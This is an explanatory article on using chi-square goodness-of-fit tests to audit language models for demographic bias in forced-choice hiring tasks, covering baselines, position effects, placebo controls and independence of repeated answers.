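# Chi-square tests of equal selection in forced-choice audits of language models

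## What does the test compare, and how is it calculated?

Researchers audit a language model for discrimination by giving it many near-identical tasks that differ in a demographic detail, such as a candidate's name, and comparing the answers. In one common design, the forced choice, the model must pick exactly one option from a list containing one member of each demographic group. Each prompt and the resulting choice make up one trial. After a few hundred trials, the auditor counts how often the model chose each group and tests whether the counts differ by more than chance would explain. Auditors usually use the chi-square goodness-of-fit test, which summarizes the differences between the observed and expected counts as a single number and converts that number into a probability.

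### A hiring audit with one name from each group

In one audit, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, told two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and Meta's Llama 3-70B-Instruct, to act as a hiring manager and choose one name for a job. They used 320 first names, 40 for each gender in each of four groups: White, Black, Hispanic and Asian. They chose names that US voter registration or mortgage records linked to their group with a probability of at least 0.8. The prompt contained no résumés, only the position, a statement that the candidates had similar education and experience, the list of names, and an instruction to reply with one name and nothing else.

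For each trial, the researchers drew one name at random from each of the four groups, all of the same gender, and shuffled the order so that no group would benefit from a fixed place in the list. They ran 200 trials for each combination of 40 occupations and two genders, for a total of 16,000 prompts. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0 so that the model returned its most probable answer. The variation between trials therefore came almost entirely from the names and their order. A model that chose the four groups equally often would pick each one about 50 times in 200 trials.

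A second version put men and women on the same list. Each prompt held eight names, one for each combination of race and gender. The researchers ran 400 trials per occupation, so the expected count was again 50 per group.

White names were the most frequent choice in most occupations. The table shows the number of occupations in which each group was chosen most often from the four-name lists. It includes only occupations where the counts differed from an equal split by more than chance would plausibly produce.

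| Model and list | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, male names | 30 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5, female names | 35 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| Llama 3, male names | 18 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 36 |
| Llama 3, female names | 29 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 39 |

With eight names on the list, both models' choices departed from an equal split in all 40 occupations. White women were the most frequent choice in 28 occupations for GPT-3.5 and in 26 for Llama 3.

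These results come from older models. Meta followed Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* notice lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The direction of the finding has not held up in newer models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively White or Black name, and had the models answer yes or no to each profile separately. GPT-3.5 answered yes to White-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White-coded names, and several favoured Black-coded ones, by up to 3.01 points. Those figures are not directly comparable with forced-choice results because the task is different, but they are reason enough not to read the 2024 percentages as a description of current systems.

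Audits of newer models still use the method. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025), for instance, reports chi-square tests for each occupation on five such models, including GPT-4o-mini.

### The hypothesis and the statistic

A significance test needs a null hypothesis exact enough to make predictions from. Here the null hypothesis is the equal-selection baseline, under which the model chooses each of the k groups with probability 1/k in every trial. The alternative hypothesis is that at least two of these probabilities differ from 1/k. It doesn't specify which group the model favours or by how much.

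If the trials are also independent of one another, the counts follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the coin-tossing (binomial) distribution to more than two outcomes. The audit of one occupation then works like 200 rolls of a fair four-sided die. Each group's count has a mean of 200 × 1/4 = 50 and a variance of 200 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 37.5, so its standard deviation is about 6.1. Counts in the mid-forties or mid-fifties are therefore unremarkable. By the multinomial formula, a model equally likely to select each group would produce exactly 50 selections for every group only about once in 2,800 audits of this size. The auditor therefore needs a measure of how uneven the counts are as a whole.

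The chi-square statistic is that measure. Writing O for a group's observed count and E for its expected count,

χ² = sum over groups of (O − E)² / E.

Squaring the differences keeps one group's surplus from cancelling another's shortfall. Dividing by E scales each squared difference to the expected count, since a difference of ten choices is more surprising when that count is 50 than when it is 500.

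For example, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-3.5 choose among male candidates for the position of poet. They report selection shares (the fraction of trials in which the model chose a given group) of 28%, 23.5%, 23.5% and 25%, which correspond to 56, 47, 47 and 50 choices out of 200 trials.

| Group | Observed | Expected | Difference | (Difference)² / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 56 | 50 | +6 | 0.72 |
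| Black | 47 | 50 | −3 | 0.18 |
| Hispanic | 47 | 50 | −3 | 0.18 |
| Asian | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 0 | 1.08 |

The statistic is 1.08. Its minimum is 0, which occurs when the model chooses every group equally often. Its maximum is n(k − 1), where n is the number of trials and k is the number of groups, which occurs when the model chooses the same group every time. For 200 trials and four groups, the maximum is 600.

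### Why chance produces a chi-square distribution

To judge whether 1.08 is large, the auditor needs to know what values the statistic would take if the model were equally likely to select each group. Those values approximately follow a chi-square distribution. The reason is easiest to see with two groups, and Penn State's *Chi-Square Goodness-of-Fit Tests* starts with that case before generalizing.

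Suppose the model chooses the first group with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. Over n trials, the first group's count has mean np and variance np(1 − p). Subtracting the mean from the count and dividing by the standard deviation gives Z. When n is large, the central limit theorem implies that Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom is the distribution of the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables, so Z² approximately follows it with d = 1. Because 1/[p(1 − p)] equals 1/p + 1/(1 − p), Z² is the sum of two fractions, one with denominator np and the other with denominator n(1 − p). The second group's deviation from its mean is the first group's with the sign reversed, so these fractions are the two terms of the chi-square statistic. The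 statistic has only one degree of freedom because either deviation determines the other.

With k groups the same thing happens in more dimensions. Take each group's deviation from its expected count and divide it by the square root of that expected count. The statistic is the sum of the squares of these scaled deviations. With four equally likely groups, each scaled deviation has a variance of 3/4, a little less than 1, and each pair has a covariance of −1/4, because a choice that goes to one group is lost to the others. (*Seven proofs of the Pearson Chi-squared independence test and its graphical interpretation* (2018) derives the general variances and covariances before proving the limit in seven ways.)

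The four scaled deviations can be treated as the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. Because the deviations must add up to zero, the point always lies in a flat three-dimensional slice of that space. Within the slice, its variance is 1 in every direction. Its squared distance from the centre is the chi-square statistic, which is therefore approximately a sum of three squared independent standard normal variables. The degrees of freedom are the number of counts free to vary, here k − 1 = 3, because once three counts are known, the total of 200 fixes the fourth. The statistic's average under the baseline is also 3, since each of its four terms has an average of 37.5/50 = 0.75.

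Karl Pearson (1900), in *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable*, reached the result by a more general route, starting with any set of correlated, normally distributed errors. Equally probable combinations of errors form an ellipsoid around the centre. Pearson rescaled the ellipsoid into a sphere, so that the probability of falling outside it depended only on its radius, χ, and the number of dimensions. He then turned to counts in groups, where the last error is fixed once the others are known, and showed that the general expression for χ² simplifies to the sum of the squared errors, each divided by its expected count.

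Pearson's first illustration is close to an audit of equal selection. The biologist W. F. R. Weldon had thrown twelve dice 26,306 times and recorded how many showed a five or a six on each throw. Pearson compared the observed frequencies of the thirteen possible counts, from none to twelve, with those expected from fair dice. The statistic was 43.87 and the probability of so large a value was 0.000016, so he concluded that the dice favoured the higher faces. When he replaced the fair-dice probability of 1/3 with the observed proportion, 0.3377, the statistic fell to 17.78 and the probability rose to 0.12. A rejection therefore applies only to the baseline used in the formula, since the same throws fitted the second set of probabilities tolerably.

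The chi-square curve is an approximation because it is smooth, while the statistic is calculated from whole-number counts and so moves in steps (of 0.04, when four groups each have an expected count of 50). *Chi-square approximation by Stein's method with application to Pearson's statistic* (2015) gives explicit bounds on the error. For smooth functions of the statistic, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size. In practice, people use a rule of thumb, which Penn State gives as an expected count of at least 5. An expected count of 50 is well above that.

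### From the statistic to a p-value

The p-value is the probability, if the baseline and the test's assumptions hold, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. Software reads it off the chi-square distribution, but for four groups Pearson's own formula is short enough for a pocket calculator:

p = P(|Z| > χ) + √(2/π) × χ × e^(−χ²/2),

where Z is a standard normal variable. For the poets χ² is 1.08 and χ is about 1.04. The first term comes to 0.299 and the second to 0.483, so p is about 0.78. An even-handed chooser would produce counts at least this uneven in roughly 78 of every 100 such audits.

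This does not mean there is a 78% chance that GPT-3.5 treats male poets equally. The calculation assumes equal treatment, so it cannot give the probability of equal treatment. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to common confusions of this kind.

The auditor sets a significance level in advance, usually 0.05, and rejects the baseline when p falls below it. With 3 degrees of freedom, this happens when the statistic exceeds 7.815. For example, counts of 65, 45, 45 and 45 give a statistic of 6.00, which is too low to reject the baseline, while counts of 68, 44, 44 and 44 give 8.64, which is high enough. The significance level is also the rate of false alarms. If the baseline were true, about one test in twenty would still reject it, which becomes a problem when an audit runs 40 tests.

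The same calculation can be repeated for every occupation using the published percentages. The next table compares poets with four other positions, using GPT-3.5's choices among male names.

| Position | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poet | 56 | 47 | 47 | 50 | 1.08 | 0.78 |
| Singer | 55 | 44 | 45 | 56 | 2.44 | 0.49 |
| Social worker | 55 | 55 | 32 | 58 | 8.76 | 0.03 |
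| Translator | 8 | 11 | 37 | 144 | 245.80 | below 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Police officer | 144 | 39 | 11 | 6 | 248.28 | below 10⁻⁵⁰ |

For police officers, the model chose the White name 144 times and the Asian name 6 times. The White count is 94 above the expected 50, which adds 94²/50 = 176.72 to the statistic, more than twenty times the value needed for rejection. The test would therefore reject equal selection for police officers under any reasonable view of the approximation or the significance level. The result for social workers is much closer to the threshold. About three quarters of their statistic comes from the low count for Hispanic names, and the counts for the other three groups are almost equal. Translators and police officers have nearly the same statistic, even though the model leaned towards Asian names for translators and White names for police officers. Squaring removes the direction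 of each difference, so the statistic has to be read together with the counts.

Nghiem and colleagues list architect, along with poet and singer, among the positions where GPT-3.5's choices of male names did not differ significantly from an equal split. But the published shares for architects correspond to counts of 100, 22, 29 and 49, which give a recalculated statistic of 74.52. The paper also counts 38 occupations as significant, which leaves only two exceptions. The mention of architects is probably a mistake, and it does not affect the headline counts.

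For the eight-name lists, only the degrees of freedom change, from 3 to 7, which raises the 0.05 threshold to 14.07. Llama 3's selections for janitors are the most evenly spread in either model, with counts from 32 for Hispanic women to 74 for Hispanic men. Their chi-square statistic is 29.36, with a p-value of about 0.0001.

### Goodness of fit is not independence

Another test shares the name, the formula and the curve, and it is easy to run by mistake. A goodness-of-fit test compares one row of counts with probabilities fixed beforehand. OpenStax's *Comparison of the Chi-Square Tests* gives uniformity, where all outcomes are equally frequent, as a typical use. A chi-square test of independence starts from a table with two factors, such as occupation and the race of the chosen candidate, and its null hypothesis is that the two are unrelated. The expected counts then come from the table's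 own row and column totals, and 1/k appears nowhere. (When the auditor fixes the number of trials per occupation, textbooks such as OpenStax's *Chapter Review* would speak of a test of homogeneity, meaning that the rows come from the same distribution. The arithmetic is identical.)

A test of equal selection and a test of independence can give opposite results on the same data. Among male names, GPT-3.5 selected 131 White, 28 Black, 19 Hispanic and 22 Asian names for attorney, and 133, 21, 22 and 24 for photographer. The test of equal selection gives statistics of 175.8 for attorney and 183.8 for photographer, strongly rejecting equal selection in both. A test of independence on the table of all eight counts gives a statistic of 1.32 on 3 degrees of freedom, with p about 0.72, because the model favored White names to nearly the same extent in both jobs. An auditor who ran only the second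 test could correctly report "no significant association between race and occupation", but most readers would wrongly conclude that the model selected the four groups equally.

### What the calculation assumes

The p-value depends on several conditions. The auditor must fix the baseline probabilities without looking at the counts. Every trial must end in exactly one of the k groups; the published shares for Llama 3's male architects add to only 97.5%, so about five of those 200 answers seem to be missing. The probabilities must be the same in every trial, and the trials must be independent. The expected counts must also be large enough for the chi-square curve to be a good approximation.

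## When is equal selection the right baseline?

The probability of 1/k comes from how an auditor builds the lists, not from how a language model usually picks names or who does the job in real life. In the hiring audit by Nghiem and colleagues, it comes mainly from putting one name per group on every list and randomizing the order again for each prompt.

### Deriving 1/k from the design

Take a model that ignores the names altogether and chooses by place in the list. Let q₁ be the probability that it takes the first name, q₂ the probability that it takes the second, and so on up to q_k. These probabilities add up to 1. Shuffling puts each group in each place with probability 1/k, so the probability that the model chooses, say, the Hispanic candidate is

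q₁ × 1/k + q₂ × 1/k + … + q_k × 1/k = 1/k.

The result is the same whether the model likes the first place, the last place or all places equally.

Most models do read the names, so the derivation must cover that case too. Suppose the choice depends on place in the list and on attributes such as experience or the length of a name, but not on group, and that these attributes have the same distribution in every group. Exchanging the labels "White" and "Black" throughout the audit would then leave the probability of every possible list unchanged, so the model must choose the two groups equally often on average. The same is true of any other pair of groups, so all k probabilities are equal. Since they add up to 1, each is 1/k.

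If each list held two White names, one Black name and one Hispanic name, the baseline would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, because a choice that ignored group would produce those shares. An equal baseline can also come from a balanced pool rather than a short list. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) made versions of each résumé for four groups, pooled them all, and used a chi-square test to check whether the résumés that a retrieval model ranked closest to a job posting were evenly divided among the groups.

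### Position effects

A position effect is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) measured one in 22 models, using 70 professions and ten job descriptions per profession. For each description, the model saw two CVs from that profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and had to choose the better candidate. It then saw the same pair in a fresh conversation with the names swapped. About 0.4% of the 30,800 choices were invalid.

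The models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases and the first-listed candidate in 63.5%, so list position mattered more than gender. Twenty-one of the 22 models significantly favoured the first-listed candidate, and the other, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, favoured the second.

A fixed order would make an effect of this size look like gender discrimination. If the man always came first, a model whose choices did not depend on gender would choose men in about 127 of 200 trials. The chi-square statistic would be 14.58 on 1 degree of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.0001.

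Auditors can't correct for position bias by subtracting a standard amount, because it varies too much. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 27 runs in which models chose between a human-written description and a model-written one. The rate of choosing the first text ranged from 10.9% to 92.3%. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models judged pairs of summaries, and swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model.

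The remedy is to vary the order of the options. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) randomized the order, which needs only one prompt per pair. Rozado ran each pair in both orders. For longer lists, an auditor can use a Latin square, an arrangement that puts each option in each position equally often, as *CCD-Bench* (2025) did with ten options.

### Why a model that always takes the first name passes

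Shuffling the list keeps name order from biasing the comparison between groups, but a model can still pass the test without considering the names. If a model always returns the first name on the list, its count for each group over 200 trials is the number of times the shuffle put that group first. Those counts follow the null hypothesis exactly, so a test at the 0.05 level would fail to reject equal selection about 95% of the time. If the auditor had instead put each of the four groups first exactly 50 times, the chi-square statistic would be zero.

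A model can pass a test of equal selection without using the candidates' qualifications, or any text after the first line. To find out whether qualifications affect its choices, the auditor needs other trials in which one candidate is clearly better qualified.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that models use order to express indifference when a prompt does not allow a tie. In its experiments, preference models predicted held-out choices better when they were fitted to answers averaged over both orders. On this view, taking the first of four equally qualified names is harmless. That may well be right for lists of bare names, but it is less reassuring for Rozado's task, where the two CVs were similar but not identical, so the model had something to compare.

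Position effects can also hide a preference between groups. Suppose the White name comes first in 25% of trials, and a model picks the first name 60% of the time and the White name the other 40%. Its White share is 0.6 × 25% + 40% = 55%, although it chose the White name whenever position didn't decide its choice. In the median run that Żatuchin examined, position decided 40% of the items. Removing those items changed how often model-written texts were chosen by an average of 14.5 percentage points, and by 42.4 points at most.

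### Labels such as "Candidate A"

When neutral labels replace names in a check for bias, the labels themselves can affect which candidate a model chooses. In a follow-up experiment, Rozado called every man "Candidate A" and every woman "Candidate B", and again presented each pair in both orders. The models chose Candidate A in 52.3% of cases. With about 30,000 choices, that small departure from 50% gives a chi-square statistic above 60 if the choices are independent. An analyst who looked only at the hidden genders would have reported a highly significant preference for men, even though the models saw no gendered names.

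Rozado then alternated the labels so that men and women were each "Candidate A" equally often, and the models chose men and women at equal rates. The labels still affected the models' choices but were no longer correlated with gender.

Dropping the labels is risky because labels may sometimes weaken a position effect. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026), models wrote multiple-choice questions, and the correct answers moved towards the first position when the options didn't have the letters A to D. This evidence is indirect, since writing questions is a different task from choosing candidates. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models still favoured candidates near the top of long lists after the researchers reversed the numbering, so the numbers were not the main cause of that preference.

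### Differences between names and between candidates

Random order does not remove differences between the names themselves. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and a common short name may be a single token while a rarer one takes several. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) examined 5,748 first names and found that token length was associated with race and ethnicity. If a model favours common or short names, and one group has more of them, the shares will differ from 1/k even if race itself has no effect.

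Nghiem and colleagues dropped names that appeared fewer than 200 times in their voter data, which removes the rarest names but does not equalize frequency among the rest. Their list of Asian women's names also includes "An", "In", "My", "Hang" and "Loan", which are ordinary English words. The counts alone don't show whether a model is reacting to ethnicity or to a string that doesn't look like a name. An applicant called In is passed over either way, so the cause matters less for the harm than for explaining and fixing it.

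Qualifications are easier to control, because an auditor can attach any name to any résumé. If the White candidate had the best résumé in 30% of the lists, a model that chose on merit alone would pick White candidates 30% of the time, and a large enough audit would reject equal selection. Assigning names to résumés at random removes the difference in qualifications between groups on average, and swapping names within each pair, as Rozado did, removes it exactly. Lists of names without résumés also avoid the problem.

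### When the model does not choose

Models sometimes decline to choose when given a forced-choice prompt. *On Psychology of AI* (Hämäläinen, 2025) gave three models 200 pairs of candidates whose descriptions used the same six adjectives in a different order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every time on the grounds that the candidates were the same, so an audit of Claude with these prompts would have had no choices to test. GPT-4o refused in 1.5% of cases and expressed no preference in another 2%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash answered "Neither" in 5%.

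When a few answers are missing, the expected count for each option is the number of valid answers divided by the number of options. Llama 3's published shares for male architects imply 195 valid answers out of 200, so the expected count is 195/4 = 48.75 instead of 200/4 = 50.

| Group | Observed | Expected | Difference | (Difference)² / 48.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 46 | 48.75 | −2.75 | 0.16 |
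| Black | 36 | 48.75 | −12.75 | 3.33 |
| Hispanic | 57 | 48.75 | +8.25 | 1.40 |
| Asian | 56 | 48.75 | +7.25 | 1.08 |
| Total | 195 | 195 | 0 | 5.96 |

The statistic is 5.96 (the rounded terms add up to 5.97), with a p-value of about 0.11. Leaving the expected counts at 50 would have given 5.94, so the correction hardly matters here, but it matters a great deal when more answers are missing. If a model gave 160 valid answers and chose each group exactly 40 times, expected counts of 50 would produce a statistic of 8.00, large enough to reject equal selection even though the model chose every group equally often. *CCD-Bench* sets the expected count correctly, dividing its 36,977 valid selections by ten positions to get 3,697.7.

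With the expected counts reset, the test checks only whether the model chose the groups equally often when it gave a valid answer. The result applies to all 200 trials only if the missing answers are unrelated to the group the model would otherwise have chosen. Every list contains all four groups, so the presence of a group can't explain why some lists produced no answer, but particular names might. Rozado, for instance, counted a reply as invalid if the name did not exactly match either candidate. A rule like that could discard more answers for names that a model tends to misspell.

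The finding of no significant difference for architects depends on the five missing answers. If those five architects had all been Black, the statistic would fall to 3.64 and the p-value would rise to 0.30. If all five had been Hispanic, the statistic would be 7.84, just above the significance threshold of 7.815.

### Can the model choose at random, and does it need to?

Language models are bad at choosing at random, so a common objection to the equal-selection baseline is that nobody should expect equal shares from them. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for random picks, making 200 separate calls for each kind of request at temperature 1. When asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, the model returned 42 in 78% of calls. When the researchers ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. When asked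 to flip a coin, it returned heads in 85%.

The model could write out an even distribution much more accurately than it could sample from one. When Jang and colleagues asked it to write out a set of probabilities, it misplaced only about 3% of the probability on average. When it had to draw one answer per call, it misplaced at least 43%, whatever the wording of the prompt. The problem got worse with instruction tuning.

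Newer models have the same weakness. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, told seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose at random among equivalent options. All seven fell well short of an even split, and one model chose a single option 97% of the time in a case where an even split would have been 25%. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports similar problems in 11 models across 15 probability distributions. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), strong models can produce fairly good random numbers by running code, or by working through the steps of a random-number generator in writing. Jang and colleagues found that written steps did not fix the problem in GPT-4o, so whether the second method works seems to depend on the model.

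The objection fails because the audit doesn't need the model to randomize. The baseline of 1/k in a hiring audit comes from the auditor's shuffle, not from an instruction to choose at random as in Zheng and colleagues' work. A model at temperature 0 may always return the same name for a given list, yet still choose each of four groups in a quarter of trials because the lists change between trials.

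An auditor who sent the same four names in the same order 200 times would be repeating Jang's experiment with names instead of numbers. If a model answers heads in 85% of 200 calls, the chi-square statistic is 98, but that is not discrimination against tails. Likewise, a large statistic from a single fixed list of names would show only that the model chose one name on that list more often than the others.

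### Why an audit needs a placebo comparison

Jang's results still leave the concern that a model favouring one number may also favour certain names, and that a handful of those names in one group could raise that group's share. A placebo comparison measures how large such effects are by running the same forced choice with options that do not differ in demographic group.

For Nghiem's design, an auditor could divide the 40 White men's names into four sets of ten and run the usual 200 trials with one name from each set. The sets must stay the same because, if the auditor divided the names afresh for every prompt, the sets would by symmetry have equal shares on average, and the placebo could detect only a programming error. With fixed sets, any excess over chance comes from the individual names. If placebo statistics of 30 or 40 were common, a statistic of 35 in the real comparison would be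 poor evidence of a preference between racial groups.

Several audits have used controls of this kind:

- Seshadri and colleagues replaced names with others from the same group that were about equally frequent in a large body of training text. The retrieval models dropped résumés from the top of the ranking about as often as they did after a change of race or gender, which averaged about 32% on the synthetic résumés.
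- *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, swapped names within the same race and gender. It also ran 500 identical cases twice at temperature 0 to see how often the answer changed by itself.
- *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the neutral word "standing" at the same point in a prompt. The average change in F1, an accuracy score, was +0.025 for "White", +0.102 for "Black" and −0.008 for "standing".

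Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, likewise included lists whose names all came from one group.

The measure used by Seshadri and colleagues counts every résumé that drops out of the top ranks, whichever group gains, so equal instability under both kinds of name change does not rule out a preference for one group on average. The same retrieval models selected groups unevenly in about 31% of occupations when the researchers pooled the job postings for each occupation. A forced-choice placebo should therefore use selection shares, the same measure as the main test.

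The choice of neutral option also needs care. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) replaces a name with invented words such as "Zephyrox" and notes that this also changes whether the text contains a recognizable name. Real names from a single group are a closer match.

Nghiem and colleagues ran no placebo of this kind, but their data contain a partial substitute. GPT-3.5 was given men's names from the same pool for every job, yet it favoured White names for police officers and Asian names for translators. A general preference for short or common names can't explain both results, so whatever drives the choice has to connect the names with the occupation.

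### Labour-force and applicant-pool shares

Some readers will find 25% an odd target for a profession in which no group's share is close to 25%. Nghiem and colleagues also compared the models' choices with the US workforce, using 2023 Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 30 of the 40 occupations. The table compares some of those figures with GPT-3.5's choices among men's names.

| Percentage | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
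|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-selection baseline | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Software engineer, GPT-3.5 | 54.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 31.0 |
| Software developer, US workforce | 54.6 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 36.2 |
| Translator, GPT-3.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 18.5 | 72.0 |
| Interpreter or translator, US workforce | 77.3 | 5.7 | 42.8 | 12.2 |

For software engineers, the chi-square test strongly rejects equal selection, with a statistic of 119.16, but the choices closely resemble the workforce. The workforce shares add up to more than 100% because Hispanic workers can belong to any race, so the test can't use them directly. Dropping the Hispanic counts and rescaling the other three groups allows a rough comparison. The statistic is then 70.1 against equal thirds (p < 10⁻¹⁵) and 1.4 against workforce shares (p ≈ 0.49). For translators, the choices are far from both baselines.

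Equal selection is the baseline for testing whether the choice between comparable candidates depends on their group, while workforce shares are the baseline for testing whether the people chosen resemble the people who now do the job. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) lists the corresponding ideas separately, as counterfactual fairness (whether the output changes when only the group changes) and demographic representation.

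In a hiring audit, a model that matches the workforce favors some groups over others. Every list offers one equally qualified candidate from each group, so a model whose selections are 54.6% White chooses the White candidate over equally qualified rivals more than half the time. In real use, this preference would compound the majority's larger share of applicants. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants belong to a majority group, and a model is four times as likely to choose any one of them as any one of the other 20, to match a workforce that is 80% majority. The majority would receive 320/340, or 94%, of the jobs.

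Workforce shares suit tasks in which the model invents people instead of choosing among them. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had four models write more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 occupations. There was no list of candidates, so nothing in the design implied equal shares, and the study compared the profiles with the actual workforce. White workers' share of the profiles was 31 percentage points below their share of the workforce, and Hispanic workers' share was 17 points above. The paper still calls the workforce figures a descriptive baseline and not an ideal, because a model that reproduced them exactly would also reproduce existing inequalities.

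The gender makeup of the workforce can still help explain a departure from equal selection. In Rozado's study, models chose women more often in professions that employ more women, with a correlation of 0.48. This pattern suggests that the models draw on occupational stereotypes, although showing that their choices are uneven still requires the equal baseline.

For a system already in use, the natural baseline is each group's share of the applicants. If 60% of equally qualified applicants are White, a process that ignores race will choose White applicants about 60% of the time. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) uses a measure built on this idea, the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by another's. In a forced-choice audit, every group supplies the same number of candidates, so the applicant-pool baseline is equal selection, and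 equal shares give an adverse impact ratio of 1. With real applicants, the auditor has to replace 1/k with each group's share of the pool and account for differences in qualifications that random assignment would have balanced.

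## Are repeated model answers independent trials?

Two trials are independent when the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of the other. The chi-square test requires independence because it assumes that each group's count has a variance of 37.5 in 200 trials. If some trials just repeat others, the true variance is larger and the test rejects equal selection too often. Whether a language model's answers are independent depends on what the auditor changes between trials and how widely the conclusion is meant to apply.

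### Where the randomness comes from

A model's answer can differ from the previous one for at least five reasons. The table shows how each applied in the hiring audit by Nghiem and colleagues.

| Source of variation | How it arises | In the hiring audit |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | Above temperature 0, software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities | Switched off (temperature 0) |
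| Names | The auditor draws names from a pool | New draw for every trial |
| Order | The auditor shuffles the list | New shuffle for every trial |
| Wording | The auditor rephrases the instructions | One template throughout |
| Server | Calculations differ slightly from call to call | Possible, especially for GPT-3.5, which ran on OpenAI's servers |

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers, because a model's output can depend on how many requests the server handles together. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. The differences disappeared when the lab used software that removes this dependence. A one-name answer leaves much less room for such differences than a long completion does.

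Repeated calls on one prompt can be independent draws and still give little information about other prompts. Suppose that, at temperature 1, a model has a 70% chance of choosing Luke from a particular list. Each fresh call is an independent draw, so 200 calls estimate that chance to within a few percentage points. They don't show what the model would do if the list had Wyatt in place of Luke. Lin (2027) likewise notes in *From Prompts to Constructs* that fresh calls may be independent draws from a model's output distribution, but that an analyst who treats 1,000 of them as 1,000 participants gets confidence intervals that are far too narrow.

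Even this limited independence requires a new conversation for each trial. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models for yes-or-no judgments on code, forum comments and meals, either in a clean conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The earlier answers moved the probability of "no" by about five percentage points on average, and five exchanges had as much effect as fifty. Choosing a candidate is a different task, but a new conversation avoids the risk of a similar effect. The auditor should also check whether the software reuses stored answers. According to Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, some research software saves a model's reply and returns the copy when the same prompt is repeated, so the repeat isn't a new draw.

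### Ten lists with twenty answers each

Suppose an auditor draws 10 lists of four names and sends each one 20 times at temperature 0, and the model returns the same name every time it gets the same list. The 200 answers contain only as much information as 10 trials, because the first answer to each list determines the other 19.

The chi-square statistic doesn't adjust for this. If a group wins on c lists, its count of 20c adds (20c − 50)²/50 to the statistic. That is 20 times the (c − 2.5)²/2.5 it would add in an analysis of ten trials. Under the equal-selection baseline, the statistic therefore averages 60 instead of 3.

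The most even split of ten lists among four groups is 3, 3, 2 and 2, which gives counts of 60, 60, 40 and 40 and a statistic of 8.00. This exceeds the threshold of 7.815, so the test rejects equal selection whichever groups the model picks. Counting each list once removes the inflation, but the expected count is then only 2.5 per group, which is too low for the chi-square approximation to be reliable, so the auditor needs more lists.

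A higher temperature helps only partly. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example with right-or-wrong questions whose chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single score then has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from the sampling of answers. Asking each question 20 times reduces the sampling part to 1/120 but doesn't change the 1/12. Ten questions with 20 answers each therefore give about the same precision as 27 independent answers. At temperature 0, all of the variance comes from differences between questions, so the 200 answers give the same precision as ten independent ones.

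When every trial uses a new question, the variance per answer in this example is 1/4 at either temperature. An audit that draws a new list for each trial therefore loses no precision by using temperature 0. Miller still advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can change the behaviour under study.

How much repeated answers help depends on the task. Didenko and colleagues cite a model fitted by Żatuchin in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that averaging repeated answers can make a comparison between two models much more precise. When two models answer the same questions, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, leaving mostly sampling noise. A test of equal selection for one model has no such cancellation, so adding new lists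 helps more than repeating the same ones.

### Why redrawing the names works

With 40 names in each of four groups, Nghiem and colleagues could form 2.56 million (40⁴) sets of four names for each gender. Each set can be ordered in 24 ways, which makes about 61 million lists. The chance that at least two of the 200 trials for an occupation used the same four names is below 1%.

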